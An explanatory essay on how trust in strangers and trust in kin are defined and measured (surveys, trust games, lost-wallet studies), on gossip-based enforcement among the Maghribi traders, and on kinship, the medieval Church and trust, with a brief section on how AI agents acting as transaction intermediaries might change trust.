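# Trust in Strangers, Trust in Kin, and AI Agents as Intermediaries

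## What trust in strangers is and how it is measured

Trust in strangers is the expectation that people one does not know will deal honestly even when they could gain by cheating. Economists, political scientists and psychologists study it because much modern trade is between people who have never met and will not meet again. AI agents, programs that search, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf, have begun to act as intermediaries in some of these trades. Whether they make people more or less trusting of one another depends first on how researchers define and measure trust.

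Someone might buy a used bicycle for $300 from a cousin or from a seller she found online. With the cousin, she relies on knowing that he looks after his things and that he owned up to the dent in the last bicycle he sold. She also relies on his having a reason to be honest, since he will see her at the next family dinner. She knows none of this about the online seller. If the website holds her payment in escrow until she confirms that the bicycle arrived as described, she can buy without judging the seller's character. If she has to send cash in advance, with no escrow or ratings, she can rely only on her sense of how people generally behave.

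Generalized trust is the expectation that most people, including strangers, will deal honestly. Particularized trust is limited to specific people or groups, such as kin, friends or fellow villagers. Newton and Zmerli (2011), in *Three forms of trust and their association*, note that scholars use the term "particularized trust" in two ways. Some use it for trust based on long and close contact with a person. The political scientist Eric Uslaner instead defines it as "faith only in your own kind", which doesn't require acquaintance, so a believer might trust any member of the same church and nobody outside it. The radius of trust is how wide a circle of people someone trusts.

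People can trust strangers without trusting family and friends less. Newton and Zmerli concluded from a survey of many countries that trust in one's own circle seems to be necessary but not sufficient for trust in people at large. Freitag and Traunmüller (2009) likewise found in *Spheres of Trust*, using German data, that the two kinds of trust are separate but tend to rise together.

All of these are the buyer's expectations, whereas trustworthiness means that the seller actually deals honestly when they could gain by cheating.

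Part of what the buyer relies on with her cousin is what Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, called assurance, which they separated from trust. They defined trust as a tendency to view someone favorably when one knows too little about him to be sure. Assurance is the perception that the other party's incentives will make him cooperate, whatever his character. The family dinner gives the buyer assurance about her cousin. Escrow gives her assurance about the online seller, because he does not get the money if he ships a broken bicycle. She can expect a sound one even if she thinks he is a crook. She has traded with a stranger without trusting him, though she does have to rely on the escrow company.

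Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer make a similar distinction in *Trust versus Rationality*. They argue that when one person can force another to be trustworthy, the situation hardly involves trust and should be called something else. Similarly, *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust* argues that market dealings need little personal trust when courts punish traders who break contracts.

This distinction led the Yamagishis to expect less trust in people in general in Japan than in the United States, contrary to the common picture of Japan as a high-trust society. They argued that long committed relationships, in which each side can count on the other's cooperation, play a larger part in Japan, while trust lets people leave such relationships for better offers elsewhere. Their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans found that the Americans were more trusting of people in general,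 and the Japanese were more inclined to see a use in dealing through personal relations. Those samples were not nationally representative, but Yamagishi, in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, cites a study with representative samples in which 47 percent of Americans and 26 percent of Japanese said that people can be trusted. A society can apparently have dependable business relations even if its people have a fairly low opinion of strangers.

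### The survey question

Those percentages come from a version of the question used in most international comparisons of trust. Respondents say either that most people can be trusted or that one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked Americans this question since 1972, and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, uses nearly the same wording.

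*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) collects criticisms of the survey question. The question is vague, and it allows only two answers about what is presumably a matter of degree. The answers also aren't opposites, because one is a judgment about other people's honesty and the other is about one's own willingness to take risks. Someone who believes that nine people in ten are honest may still be careful, for example by counting her change.

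The meaning of an answer also depends on whom the respondent pictures. A person who hears "most people" and thinks of her village is answering a different question from a person who thinks of a crowded train. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) call this the radius problem. To estimate its size, they used items the World Values Survey had recently added on trust in in-groups (one's own circle) and out-groups (people beyond it). For each of 51 countries, they compared answers to these items with answers to the standard question to see which kind of trust the standard question measured.

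In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant out-groups, so the old question does roughly measure trust in strangers there. But the radius was substantially narrower in Confucian countries and wider in wealthy ones, and some countries' rankings changed dramatically once the three researchers adjusted for it. A high raw score in a country with a narrow radius may mostly reflect trust in colleagues and neighbors.

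Even a wide radius of trust has limits. Reeskens (2013), in *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?*, compared people's answers to the trust question with their tolerance of various groups in 29 European societies. People who said that most people can be trusted were more accepting of cultural minorities and people with deviant behavior than those who said one cannot be too careful, but they were not substantially more tolerant of political extremists.

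### The trust game

Survey respondents risk nothing by their answers, so experimental economists prefer to watch people decide with money at stake. Their usual method is the trust game, which Berg and colleagues introduced in the 1990s as the "investment game". Two players play once and never learn each other's identity. The first gets $10 and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player may then return any part of the tripled sum or keep it all.

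Suppose the first player sends $6 and keeps $4. The second player receives $18. If she returns $9, he finishes with $13 and she with $9, and both do better than if he had kept his $10 and left her with nothing. If she keeps the whole $18, he finishes with $4 and can do nothing about it. A second player who cared only about money would always keep everything, and a first player who foresaw this would send nothing. Real players send and return much more than that. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

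The first of those readings is doubtful because people send money for several reasons. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which Cox isolated one of them, generosity. Some players faced the ordinary game and sent $5.97 on average. Others faced a version in which the recipient could not return anything, and they sent $3.63. So perhaps three fifths of the money sent in the ordinary game reflects generosity rather than trust. Generosity is cheap in this game because the recipient gets three dollars for each dollar sent.

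Fear of betrayal has the opposite effect. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked players for the lowest share of honest partners at which they would take the chance. Players demanded a higher share when a person would decide the outcome than when a lottery with the same odds would. People seem to mind losing money to a cheat more than losing it to bad luck, and a player who holds back for this reason may still think well of strangers.

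Fetchenhauer and Dunning found the reverse with a simpler choice. Each player had $5 and could keep it or hand it to a partner. Money handed over became $20, and the partner either returned $10 or kept everything. The researchers told one group of players that 46 percent of the partners in their pool had already chosen to return the money. At those odds, handing over $5 brings back $4.60 on average, so a player who wants to make money should keep it. When offered a lottery with the same odds and prizes, 28.6 percent gambled, but 54.3 percent handed the money to a partner. When 80 percent of partners returned the money, the difference disappeared.

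Dunning argues that people trust strangers partly because they feel they should. Refusing amounts to treating the other person as a cheat, which most people are reluctant to do openly. In a 2014 experiment he ran with colleagues in Cologne, 54 percent of players trusted the other participant to share, 24 percent kept the money and 22 percent chose a third option, having the other participant flip a coin (Medical Xpress, 2014). Dunning attributed the excess trust to feelings such as anxiety or guilt at failing a social duty. In *Obligation at zero acquaintance*, Dunning, Fetchenhauer and Schloesser (2020) claim that people trust complete strangers even while privately expecting them to exploit that trust.

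Another possible explanation for the 46 percent result is that players disliked leaving their partner with nothing. In that game the partner got nothing unless the player handed over the $5, whereas in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's version both players received $10 if the first one declined. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi raise this possibility but note that such kindness should also have shown up among players with honest partners, and it did not. The obligation account looks stronger, though the experiments differ in enough ways that nobody has settled why one found people warier of humans than of lotteries and the other found the opposite.

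How people play the game also depends on its wording. In one experiment, players trusted more when the instructions called the other players "partners" than when they called them "opponents". Cronk ran the game among the Maasai and, in half the sessions, called it an *osotua* game, after the local word for a bond that grows out of gifts given in response to genuine need. Both players sent less in those sessions. A researcher who did not know the word might have reported a drop in trust, when the name had changed the players' idea of how they should behave.

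Trusting behavior is also a poor predictor of a person's own honesty. Chaudhuri and Gangadharan had the same people play both sender and receiver. Those who sent at least half of their money later returned an average of 16 percent of what they received, and those who sent less returned 18 percent, which is no real difference. Trustworthy players did tend to be more trusting. Those who returned at least a third of what they received had sent an average of $5.33, compared with $3.82 for the rest.

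### Lost wallets

Field experiments with lost wallets avoid the artificial setting because the people in them do not know they are being studied. In the largest, *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The assistant told a front-desk employee at a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office that he had found the wallet in the street and was in a hurry, then left. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

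Employees reported 40 percent of the empty wallets and 51 percent of those with money, and the pattern held in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also used wallets containing $94.15, and reporting rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the small sum and 72 percent with the large one. Cohn and colleagues attributed this to concern for the owner combined with a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief, which grows with the sum. The 299 people they asked to predict the American figures expected the opposite, with average guesses of 73 percent for an empty wallet, 65 percent for the small sum and 55 percent for the large one. Economists did only a little better.

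The wallets measure trustworthiness, not whether the employee trusts anyone, and they cover only people at front desks in large cities. They may not even measure honesty in the same way everywhere. China came last in the original study, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment there, counting wallets recovered as well as emails received. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do the Chinese rank last for honesty?"), only 27.4 percent of owners got an email, but the team recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets. Many employees had kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner to come back.

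Yang and colleagues attributed this to collectivism, but Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn found that the link between collectivism and safekeeping came from an error in the regressions and disappeared when they corrected it. The gap between emails and recovered wallets does not depend on that link.

Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China ...*, suspected that email was the obstacle to reporting wallets, because few ordinary people in China use it. They put a code for the messaging app WeChat on 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, and finders reported 59.3 percent of them. The original rate for comparable wallets was 7 percent, though the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. In an accompanying online experiment, people who suspected a scam were less willing to report a wallet, and a message assuring them that it was not a scam made them even less willing.

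Despite these faults, the wallet studies help show whether survey answers are related to behavior, which the other measures leave unclear. In the trust game the link is weak. Several studies found that answers to the "most people" question did not predict how much a player sent, though one found that they predicted how much a player returned. Across countries the link is much stronger. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) compared wallet reporting with answers to the survey question and found a correlation of 0.58, or 0.69 after correcting for measurement error. The paper's checks suggest that differences in email use do not explain the pattern. A different survey question, chosen because it predicts what first movers do in the trust game, was a poor predictor of which countries' wallets were returned. The "most people" question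 seems to work best as a rough measure of how honest the strangers around the respondent are, and less well as a predictor of what that respondent will risk.

### What would count as eroding or rebuilding trust

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between two parties to a deal and advises, searches, negotiates, vouches, pays or judges disputes. Suppose one vets sellers, holds the buyer's payment and refunds her when the goods are bad, and purchases from unknown sellers double. This gain in trade is probably welcome, but assurance is enough to explain it. The buyers' opinion of strangers may be unchanged, or worse.

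AI intermediaries erode trust in strangers if their users start giving less trusting answers to questions about people outside their own circle, or act more warily toward strangers in settings where no AI system, platform or refund protects them. They rebuild trust if those answers and that behavior become more trusting. A change in sales is not evidence that trust has eroded or been rebuilt.

A test of whether AI agents change trust in strangers has to combine the survey question with the items on in-groups and out-groups, because the average answer can hold steady while respondents come to picture a smaller circle of people. Participants have to play the trust game without the agent, and the researcher needs a comparison group without access to one, since people who adopt agents may have been more or less trusting to begin with. The test should also include lost-wallet reporting, as a measure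 of whether people still treat strangers honestly, which could change even if trust doesn't.

If Dunning is right, survey answers about trust could fall before behavior changes, because people will keep handing money to strangers after they stop expecting it back. They do this because it is awkward to refuse someone themselves. An agent that declines on its user's behalf removes that awkwardness, and users who get used to this might find it easier to turn strangers down in person.

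## How families and close groups keep dealings honest

A woman who buys a bicycle from her cousin has several reasons to expect an honest sale. He is fond of her, and they will deal with each other again. If he cheats her, the rest of the family will hear about it, and some will hold it against him. Villages, congregations and trading communities keep their members honest in much the same way, though they usually rely less on affection and more on gossip.

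Affection discourages a seller from cheating by making him care about the buyer's losses. Suppose cheating would gain him $70 and cost her $100. If he minds her losses 70 percent as much as his own, he has nothing to gain. If she were a stranger whose losses he minded only 10 percent as much as his own, he would still come out the equivalent of $60 ahead.

The other reasons are what the Yamagishis called assurance, because they would keep even a cousin with no conscience honest. *Trust and Strength of Family Ties* (Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues, 2023) describes the family as an "assurance system", and it is probably the strongest one. People enter it by birth or marriage and find it much harder to leave than a club or a business network, so a cousin who cheats can't switch families the way a club member who cheats can switch clubs.

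### What cheating costs inside a group

A small example shows how much repeated dealing and gossip each contribute to honest dealing. Suppose people trade in pairs, one trade per round. An honest trade pays each side 5. Someone who cheats gets 12 in that round, a gain of 7 over trading honestly. People also value money less the later it comes. At a discount factor of 0.95, a payment due next round is worth 95 percent of the same payment today, so an endless stream of 5 a round, starting next round, is worth 5 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 95 today.

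If the same two people meet every round, a person who cheats gains 7 and loses 95, so he stays honest. In a larger group, he has only a chance p of meeting the same partner again in any round. If only the victim retaliates, by refusing to trade with him from then on, he loses his 5 only in the rounds when he would have met her, for a total expected loss of 95p. He therefore has no reason to cheat as long as 95p is at least 7, which means p has to be at least about 0.074.

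With random matching, p is one divided by the number of other people in the group. In a group of 14, p is 1/13 and a cheater loses 7.3, just enough to deter cheating. In a group of 15, the loss falls to 6.8 and cheating becomes worthwhile. So retaliation by victims alone can keep only about 14 people honest. Real groups do better where people have regular partners, since a shopkeeper and a daily customer will meet again however large the town is.

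Gossip changes the sum. If news of the cheating reaches a share q of the cheat's future partners, and they refuse him too, cheating costs him 95q. The size of the group has dropped out. Honesty needs q to be at least 0.074 in a group of 14 or of 14,000, so long as news travels. The catch is that 7.4 percent of 140 people is about 10, and word of mouth can reach 10 people in an afternoon. In a group of 14,000 it is about 1,000 people, most of whom have never heard of the victim. (Online ratings are a way of raising q among people who do not gossip with each other.)

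News of cheating also has to spread quickly. If everyone hears, but only after 50 rounds, the loss from cheating today falls to 95 × 0.95^50, or about 7.3. With any longer delay, cheating is worthwhile even though everyone eventually finds out. The more someone could gain by cheating, the more of his future partners must hear of it to keep him honest. Someone who could gain 50 stays honest only if more than half of them will hear, and no amount of gossip deters a person who could gain more than 95.

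People whom the cheat never harmed may also refuse to deal with him, though each refusal gives up a trade worth 5 if he is honest. The economic historian Avner Greif explains this without assuming any public spirit. Suppose a group of 100 has one outcast, and 98 of the others shun him. If the last one deals with him anyway, the outcast has only this relationship left to lose. He will meet this partner again about one round in 99, so cheating loses him 0.96 in future trade and gains him 7. He will therefore cheat, and the last trader, who can foresee this, refuses him out of self-interest.

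The same reasoning explains why honesty weakens at the edge of a group. An outsider does not expect to deal with the members again, so p is close to zero. His neighbors and customers at home are unlikely to hear what he did, so q is also close to zero. A member who trades with him can rely only on the outsider's character, which the group knows nothing about from gossip.

### The Maghribi traders

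Greif developed this argument to explain the dealings of the Maghribis, Jewish traders from the Muslim West, mainly North Africa, who did business all over the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could save himself a voyage by having a colleague in Palermo sell his goods there. But the colleague could report a lower price than he got and pocket the difference. Historians know about these dealings from hundreds of business letters that survived in the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat where people deposited old papers that might contain the name of God.

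According to *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993), Maghribi traders kept their overseas agents honest through a coalition. Members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. A known cheat also lost protection against being cheated, because an agent who cheated him was not considered a cheat.

The letters describe a trader in Jerusalem, Abūn ben Sadaqa, who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He complained to a former associate that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in those lands would do business with him. Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo, sold a colleague's pepper at a low price and later got a higher price for his own. The law did not require him to share the gain, but he did. He was planning to do less business with this colleague in future,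 so Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation with other traders.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected nearly all of this. Their main objection was that the Maghribis used courts. Traders went to Jewish judges to register partnerships, have letters certified, and complain about unpaid loans. They also used Muslim courts, and the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay.

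They also pointed out that Maghribis did business with outsiders. One large merchant sold his flax through what a historian of the Geniza called "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". If fear of exclusion from the group had been all that kept agents honest, we would expect merchants to have hired only members.

Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled quickly or reliably among the traders. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a full year after he had died. Rumors were often wrong or disputed, and a false accusation might even be profitable if the accused trader could regain his standing by paying compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie also cite Khallūf, who wrote to the owner of the pepper that he would never have become his partner if he had listened to what people said. Evidently Khallūf had heard bad things about the man and gone ahead anyway.

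In his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) says he never denied that courts existed, and that the question is whether merchants relied on them to keep agents honest. In the main collection of 745 documents, he finds at most six court papers that might reflect a dispute with an agent. There are 13 court cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, although merchants might hire agents for decades and so had more chances to end up in a dispute with one. By his count, Edwards and Ogilvie cite at most four separate disputes between Maghribis, one of them 13 times.

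He also counts outsiders. The documents mention at least 550 of the Maghribis' associates, but at most ten Muslim agents or partners. In Genoa, between 1155 and 1164, people from elsewhere sent or carried at least 18 percent of the value that went abroad through agents.

Part of the dispute is over how to translate individual words. Edwards and Ogilvie inferred that Abūn's accusers had gone before a judge, because the English translation of his letter mentions a "court". Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, which can mean any hall or courtyard where people gather.

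A low number of lawsuits is weak evidence by itself. Greif concedes that there would be few cases whether the court frightened every agent into honesty or nobody bothered to use it. He therefore relies on other signs that the Jewish court had little power over agents. It awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payment, and struggled to reach people who moved away. One trader who turned to it in 1085 had been trying to get an account from his partner since about 1075.

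The content of the merchants' letters is better evidence for his side. About 15 percent of it discusses how other traders had behaved, more than any other subject except the reporting of transactions. Merchants who cared only about how agents had treated them would have had little reason to write so much about other traders' conduct. By contrast, an archive of thousands of letters from sixteenth-century Genoa contains none that spreads details of a deal to an outsider.

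The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In their later published version, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, though they insist that it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. Goldberg's *Trade and institutions in the medieval Mediterranean* shows that the merchants used both gossip and law to manage distant agents. The strict coalition, with its closed membership and automatic boycott, probably never existed in that form. But the arithmetic above only requires that enough of a cheat's future partners hear about the cheating and care, and a loose network may be enough for that.

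It also predicts that gossip will fail when the temptation is large or the agent no longer cares about his future in the trade. Greif notes that the known cases fit. In the 1085 case, the partner had made a large profit trading with Byzantine merchants. In another, a trader sent his brother to Fustat with a valuable cargo, and the brother became an alchemist's pupil and presumably did not expect to need other merchants' good opinion again.

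### When trade outgrows gossip

Merchants who trade only within their own circle give up the gains from trading further away. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, models this trade-off with traders separated by distance, which can be geographic, economic or social. Trade with distant partners offers larger gains, since they tend to have what one's neighbors lack. But people meet their neighbors more often, and news about cheating circulates mostly among neighbors. So honesty is self-enforcing only between traders who are close enough, and the most valuable trades are the most exposed to fraud.

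In a small enough world, everyone is near enough to everyone else that all trade is honest. Once the world grows beyond that size, the extent of honest trade is likely to shrink rather than just stop growing. This could happen because people with more possible partners meet each old one less often, and a smaller share of their future partners will have heard about any one act of cheating.

Courts and police could keep dealings honest instead, but they cost money, and Dixit finds that paying for them is worthwhile only if the world is large enough. At intermediate sizes, there is too much trade for gossip to keep people honest, but not enough to support a court.

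The earlier numbers can illustrate the gap, although Dixit's own model is based on distance and works differently. Suppose a court costs 1,500 a round, however many people use it. In a village of 14, people are honest without a court, and each earns 5 a round. In a town of 200, where news of cheating reaches one future partner in twenty, a cheat gains 7 and loses only 4.75, so trade collapses. A court would restore trade worth 1,000 a round, which is less than it costs, so the town is better off without one. A court is worth its cost only when the population passes 300. Even in a town of 1,000, each resident earns 3.50 a round after paying for the court, compared with 5 in the village.

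Dixit also concludes that a large world with costly enforcement is not necessarily better off than a small community that governs itself. Larger gains from distant trade could make up the difference, but they may not. So people in a well-run village may have good reason not to want a court and a wider market until most of their neighbors want them.

### Tight kinship and distrust of outsiders

If close groups keep their members honest in ways that stop at the boundary, then societies built around such groups should treat insiders well and outsiders warily. Enke (2017), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, tested this across much of the world. He began with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, an anthropological dataset describing how more than a thousand ethnic groups lived before industrialization. From it he took six features that anthropologists associate with tight kinship:

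- families live as extended households, not as separate couples with children;
- a newly married couple is expected to join the husband's or the wife's relatives;
- cousins may marry;
- men may have several wives (or, more rarely, women several husbands);
- people trace descent through one parent's line only;
- clans live together in their own quarters or settlements.

Enke combined these into an index from 0 to 1. He then linked each historical group to people alive today, mostly by language. Western Europe and the countries its emigrants settled score low. The medieval Church's marriage rules may have loosened kin ties in Western Europe. Scores vary widely across parts of Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe.

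He compared the index with answers to the World Values Survey in about 75 countries. Going from the loosest kinship to the tightest was associated with 0.74 standard deviations more trust in neighbors (a standard deviation measures how much countries typically differ), 0.68 less trust in people met for the first time, and 1.19 less trust in foreigners. Trust in "people you know" was also lower in tight-kinship countries, which doesn't fit the theory well, although that gap could be due to chance. Trust in family was too high everywhere to compare.

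Behavior follows the same pattern. In a public goods game, players can put money into a shared pot that benefits everyone, or keep it and still benefit from what others put in. When students in 15 countries played this game with people who were presumably strangers, those from tight-kinship countries contributed much less. In another experiment, participants in 23 countries could earn more by lying to the experimenter, and the winnings they reported were about two standard deviations higher at the tight end of the kinship index than at the loose end. In 114 countries, managers of large firms in tight-kinship societies reported that more management jobs went to relatives. However, people whose ancestors had tight kinship attached more importance to helping those around them.

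Tight-kinship societies also seem to rely more on shame, which depends on an audience, and on revenge by the injured party. Loose-kinship societies seem to rely more on guilt, which a person can feel with nobody watching, and their members are more willing to pay to punish a wrong done to someone else. This fits the example of the 14 traders. Where most dealings are with people who will hear what you did, shame may be enough. In a one-time deal with a stranger, nobody will hear if you cheat, so only guilt is left to restrain you.

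None of this shows that tight kinship makes people distrust outsiders. The cause could run the other way, since people who cannot rely on strangers or courts have good reason to keep their relatives close. Something else, such as poverty, a history of conflict or predatory government, could produce both. Neighboring countries also share much of their history, so a sample of 15 or 23 countries contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Enke claims only that kinship and the ways of enforcing cooperation evolved together.

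Comparing people within one country removes some of these worries. Enke compared Europeans whose parents had immigrated and found that those with parents from tight-kinship countries trusted people in general less, even though they lived under the same courts and police as the others. The difference was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it doesn't settle the matter either. Parents who grew up among dishonest officials may pass on their caution along with their family customs, and some immigrants' children learn wariness from how their neighbors treat them.

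Among ethnic groups within the same country, those with tighter ancestral kinship showed a wider gap between trust in insiders and trust in outsiders, but answered the standard trust question much as other groups did.

### Family ties and strangers

The idea that strong families limit trust goes back at least to Edward Banfield's 1958 study of a village in southern Italy. Banfield described people who saw their interests as ending with their own household, an outlook he called "amoral familism". He argued that they could not cooperate even with their neighbors, and so could not reduce their poverty. His villagers do not fit well into Enke's index, which counts a separate household of parents and children as a mark of loose kinship. "Strong family" can mean a clan of a thousand people or a couple who look out only for their own children, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

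Ermisch and Gambetta (2008), in *Do Strong Family Ties Inhibit Trust?*, measured family ties by how often people saw their parents or grown-up children. They recruited former members of a long-running British household survey, which had already collected years of information about them. An interviewer visited each person at home and gave them a £10 note to keep or pass to an anonymous stranger. (Half the sample received £12 and could pass on £10 of it.) If the person passed it on, the stranger received £40 and could either send back £22 or keep everything. Unlike in the standard trust game, players couldn't choose to risk a smaller amount. For someone who cares only about the money, passing it on makes sense if the chance of getting £22 back is better than 10 in 22, or about 45 percent.

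About two fifths passed the money on, and about half of the strangers who received it returned £22. Of the people who saw a parent or grown-up child at least once a week, 34.4 percent trusted the stranger, compared with 50.0 percent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers took account of age, sex, home ownership and financial situation. But family contact made no clear difference to honesty. Among the strangers, 48.9 percent of those who saw family weekly returned the £22, compared with 51.6 percent of the others.

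Yamagishi's emancipation theory of trust predicts this result. Under the theory, people who are secure within a tight group feel exposed outside it, where nobody monitors anyone. Ermisch and Gambetta doubted that explanation because of their findings about neighbors. Neighbors can also watch each other, so under the theory people with close ties to their neighbors should be more wary of strangers. But those who spoke to their neighbors most days were if anything more trusting, at 47.8 percent against 35.1, though the evidence for that gap is weaker. Divorced and separated people were also more trusting, at 60.0 percent against 38.9, while people who had spent at least one recent year mainly looking after family were less trusting.

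The two researchers concluded that trust in outsiders depends on exposure to them. People with less family around them have to deal with outsiders more often, and if outsiders are mostly honest, they find that out. In this experiment, more than half of those asked were too pessimistic. They put the chance of getting their money back at less than even, when it was about even.

This explanation assumes that family ties affect trust, but wary people may simply prefer to spend their time with family. To check, Ermisch and Gambetta used the distance to the nearest parent or grown-up child, which strongly affects how often people visit and depends partly on where the relative chose to live. They found no sign that wary people were choosing closer family ties, but this isn't a strong test, because wary people may also choose to live near their relatives. Trust also did not rise steadily with distance.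 It was 42 percent among those living within 15 minutes of family, 24 percent at 15 to 30 minutes, 47 percent at 30 to 60, and 54 percent beyond an hour.

Gambetta and Ermisch returned to the problem with two other colleagues in the 2023 paper. They could not assign people to close or distant families, so they assigned them to honest or dishonest surroundings. The 141 participants, Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, played 20 rounds of a trust game with changing anonymous partners. Players trusted their partners 86 percent of the time in sessions where the payoffs rewarded honesty and 45 percent of the time in sessions where they rewarded cheating.

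In the honest sessions, people with strong family ties trusted about 12 percentage points less often than people with weak ones, after adjusting for age, education and a few other factors. In the dishonest sessions they trusted about 10 points more often, though that difference could be due to chance. People with weak ties seemed quicker to notice whether a session was honest. If they were simply more trusting by nature, Ermisch and colleagues reason, they should have trusted more in both settings.

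That counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that distrustful people cling to their families. But people who adapt quickly to new surroundings may be more likely to leave home, in which case a talent for reading strangers would explain the weak family ties rather than result from them. The sample was also small, and the participants earn money by dealing with anonymous strangers online.

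The paper describes a second way strong ties might hold back trust. Someone who has only seen honesty under supervision may attribute it entirely to the supervision. Gambetta had earlier made this argument about the Sicilian mafia, which enforces agreements so effectively that people credit the enforcers whenever anyone keeps a promise. They never find out who would have kept their promises anyway, so they do not learn to recognize honest people.

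If exposure to strangers works by teaching people what strangers are like, its effect depends on how those strangers behave. Where most of them cheat, people who deal outside the family learn that they were right to be cautious, and those who keep to the family lose little. Ermisch and colleagues therefore expect that loosening family ties in such places would do little to raise trust. Strangers there would first need some other reason to deal honestly.

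## What cities and markets did to trust in strangers

Over the past thousand years, many people came to depend less on clans and extended family, moved to cities, and began to buy what their households had once made or grown. Each change led people to deal with strangers more often, which, if Ermisch and colleagues are right, gave them more chances to learn how honest strangers were. There are no medieval surveys of trust, so researchers mostly compare people alive today whose ancestors or surroundings differed.

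### Looser kin ties

The best-known explanation for why kin ties loosened in Western Europe is the medieval Church's rules on marriage and family. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), argue that most Europeans once lived much like other farming peoples, with clans, cousin marriage and polygamy. From about 500, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church banned marriage between relatives, and by early in the second millennium the ban reached sixth cousins. The Church also ended polygamy and legal adoption, and many family lines died out because they had no legitimate heir. It often required newlyweds to set up their own household.

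In a village of a few hundred people, a ban on marrying sixth cousins leaves few possible partners, so young people would have had to look elsewhere. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small households without clans. According to the theory, people without a clan to rely on had to cooperate with strangers, and over generations they came to treat strangers more fairly and trust them more.

To test whether the Western Church affected trust in strangers, Schulz and colleagues counted how many centuries each country's population had spent under it, adjusting for later migration. They compared this with a survey index of trust in strangers, foreigners and people of other religions relative to trust in family, friends and neighbors. Across 67 countries, each extra century was associated with a score 0.18 standard deviations higher, after allowing for latitude, terrain, farmland and access to water.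 Five centuries would correspond to a large difference, 0.9 standard deviations.

A country could score high on this index because its people trust strangers more or because they trust their relatives less. The first is more likely, since *Generalizing Trust* (Delhey and Welzel 2015) found across 76 countries that trust in one's own circle is usually high, while trust in outsiders varies greatly.

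The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, and centuries spent under that church made almost no difference to the index. This suggests that the marriage rules mattered more than Christianity did, although few countries were under the Eastern Church.

Comparisons within countries show the same pattern. In Italian provinces, a doubling of the cousin-marriage rate was associated with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. Donors give to people they will never meet, so this is a fair measure of concern for strangers. Italians in provinces with almost no cousin marriage were also about twice as likely to use checks, and they kept less of their wealth in cash. Those habits are weaker evidence of trust in strangers, because someone who accepts a check may be relying on the bank.

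Schulz and colleagues also compared the grown children of immigrants living in the same European country. Those whose mothers came from countries with tighter kinship were slightly less trusting. Their trust was lower by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of kinship tightness. Enke found a similarly modest gap among immigrants' children, but his study isn't independent confirmation because both studies' measures of kinship come from the *Ethnographic Atlas*.

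Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that without a natural experiment they cannot prove causation beyond doubt. Their critics have mostly attacked the claim that the Church loosened kin ties. In Perspectives on History (2020), the historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall objected that early medieval Europe had no Church capable of imposing such rules. The surviving evidence is mostly about nobles and royalty, who often kept marrying close relatives. They also noted that cousin marriage was widespread in Europe between 1750 and 1850, which should not have happened if the Church had ended it centuries earlier.

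Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, point out that countries that share much of their history are not independent cases, a problem that also affects Enke's comparisons. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) When they reran the analysis with a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry, the estimated effect of a century under the Western Church on the tightness of kinship fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.06. They call their language tree coarse, so the second figure is rough, but it suggests that most of the original association reflects common history.

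Ancient DNA offers some evidence about family life before the bans took full effect. In *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (2026), Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues reconstructed family trees from burials in southern Germany. They found nuclear families, lifelong monogamy and strict avoidance of marriage between close relatives, which they see as a continuation of late Roman customs. If they are right, people in this region already lived in small families and married outside their close kin before the Church extended its ban to distant cousins. However, the late Roman Empire was Christian, so the Church may have helped shape those customs too.

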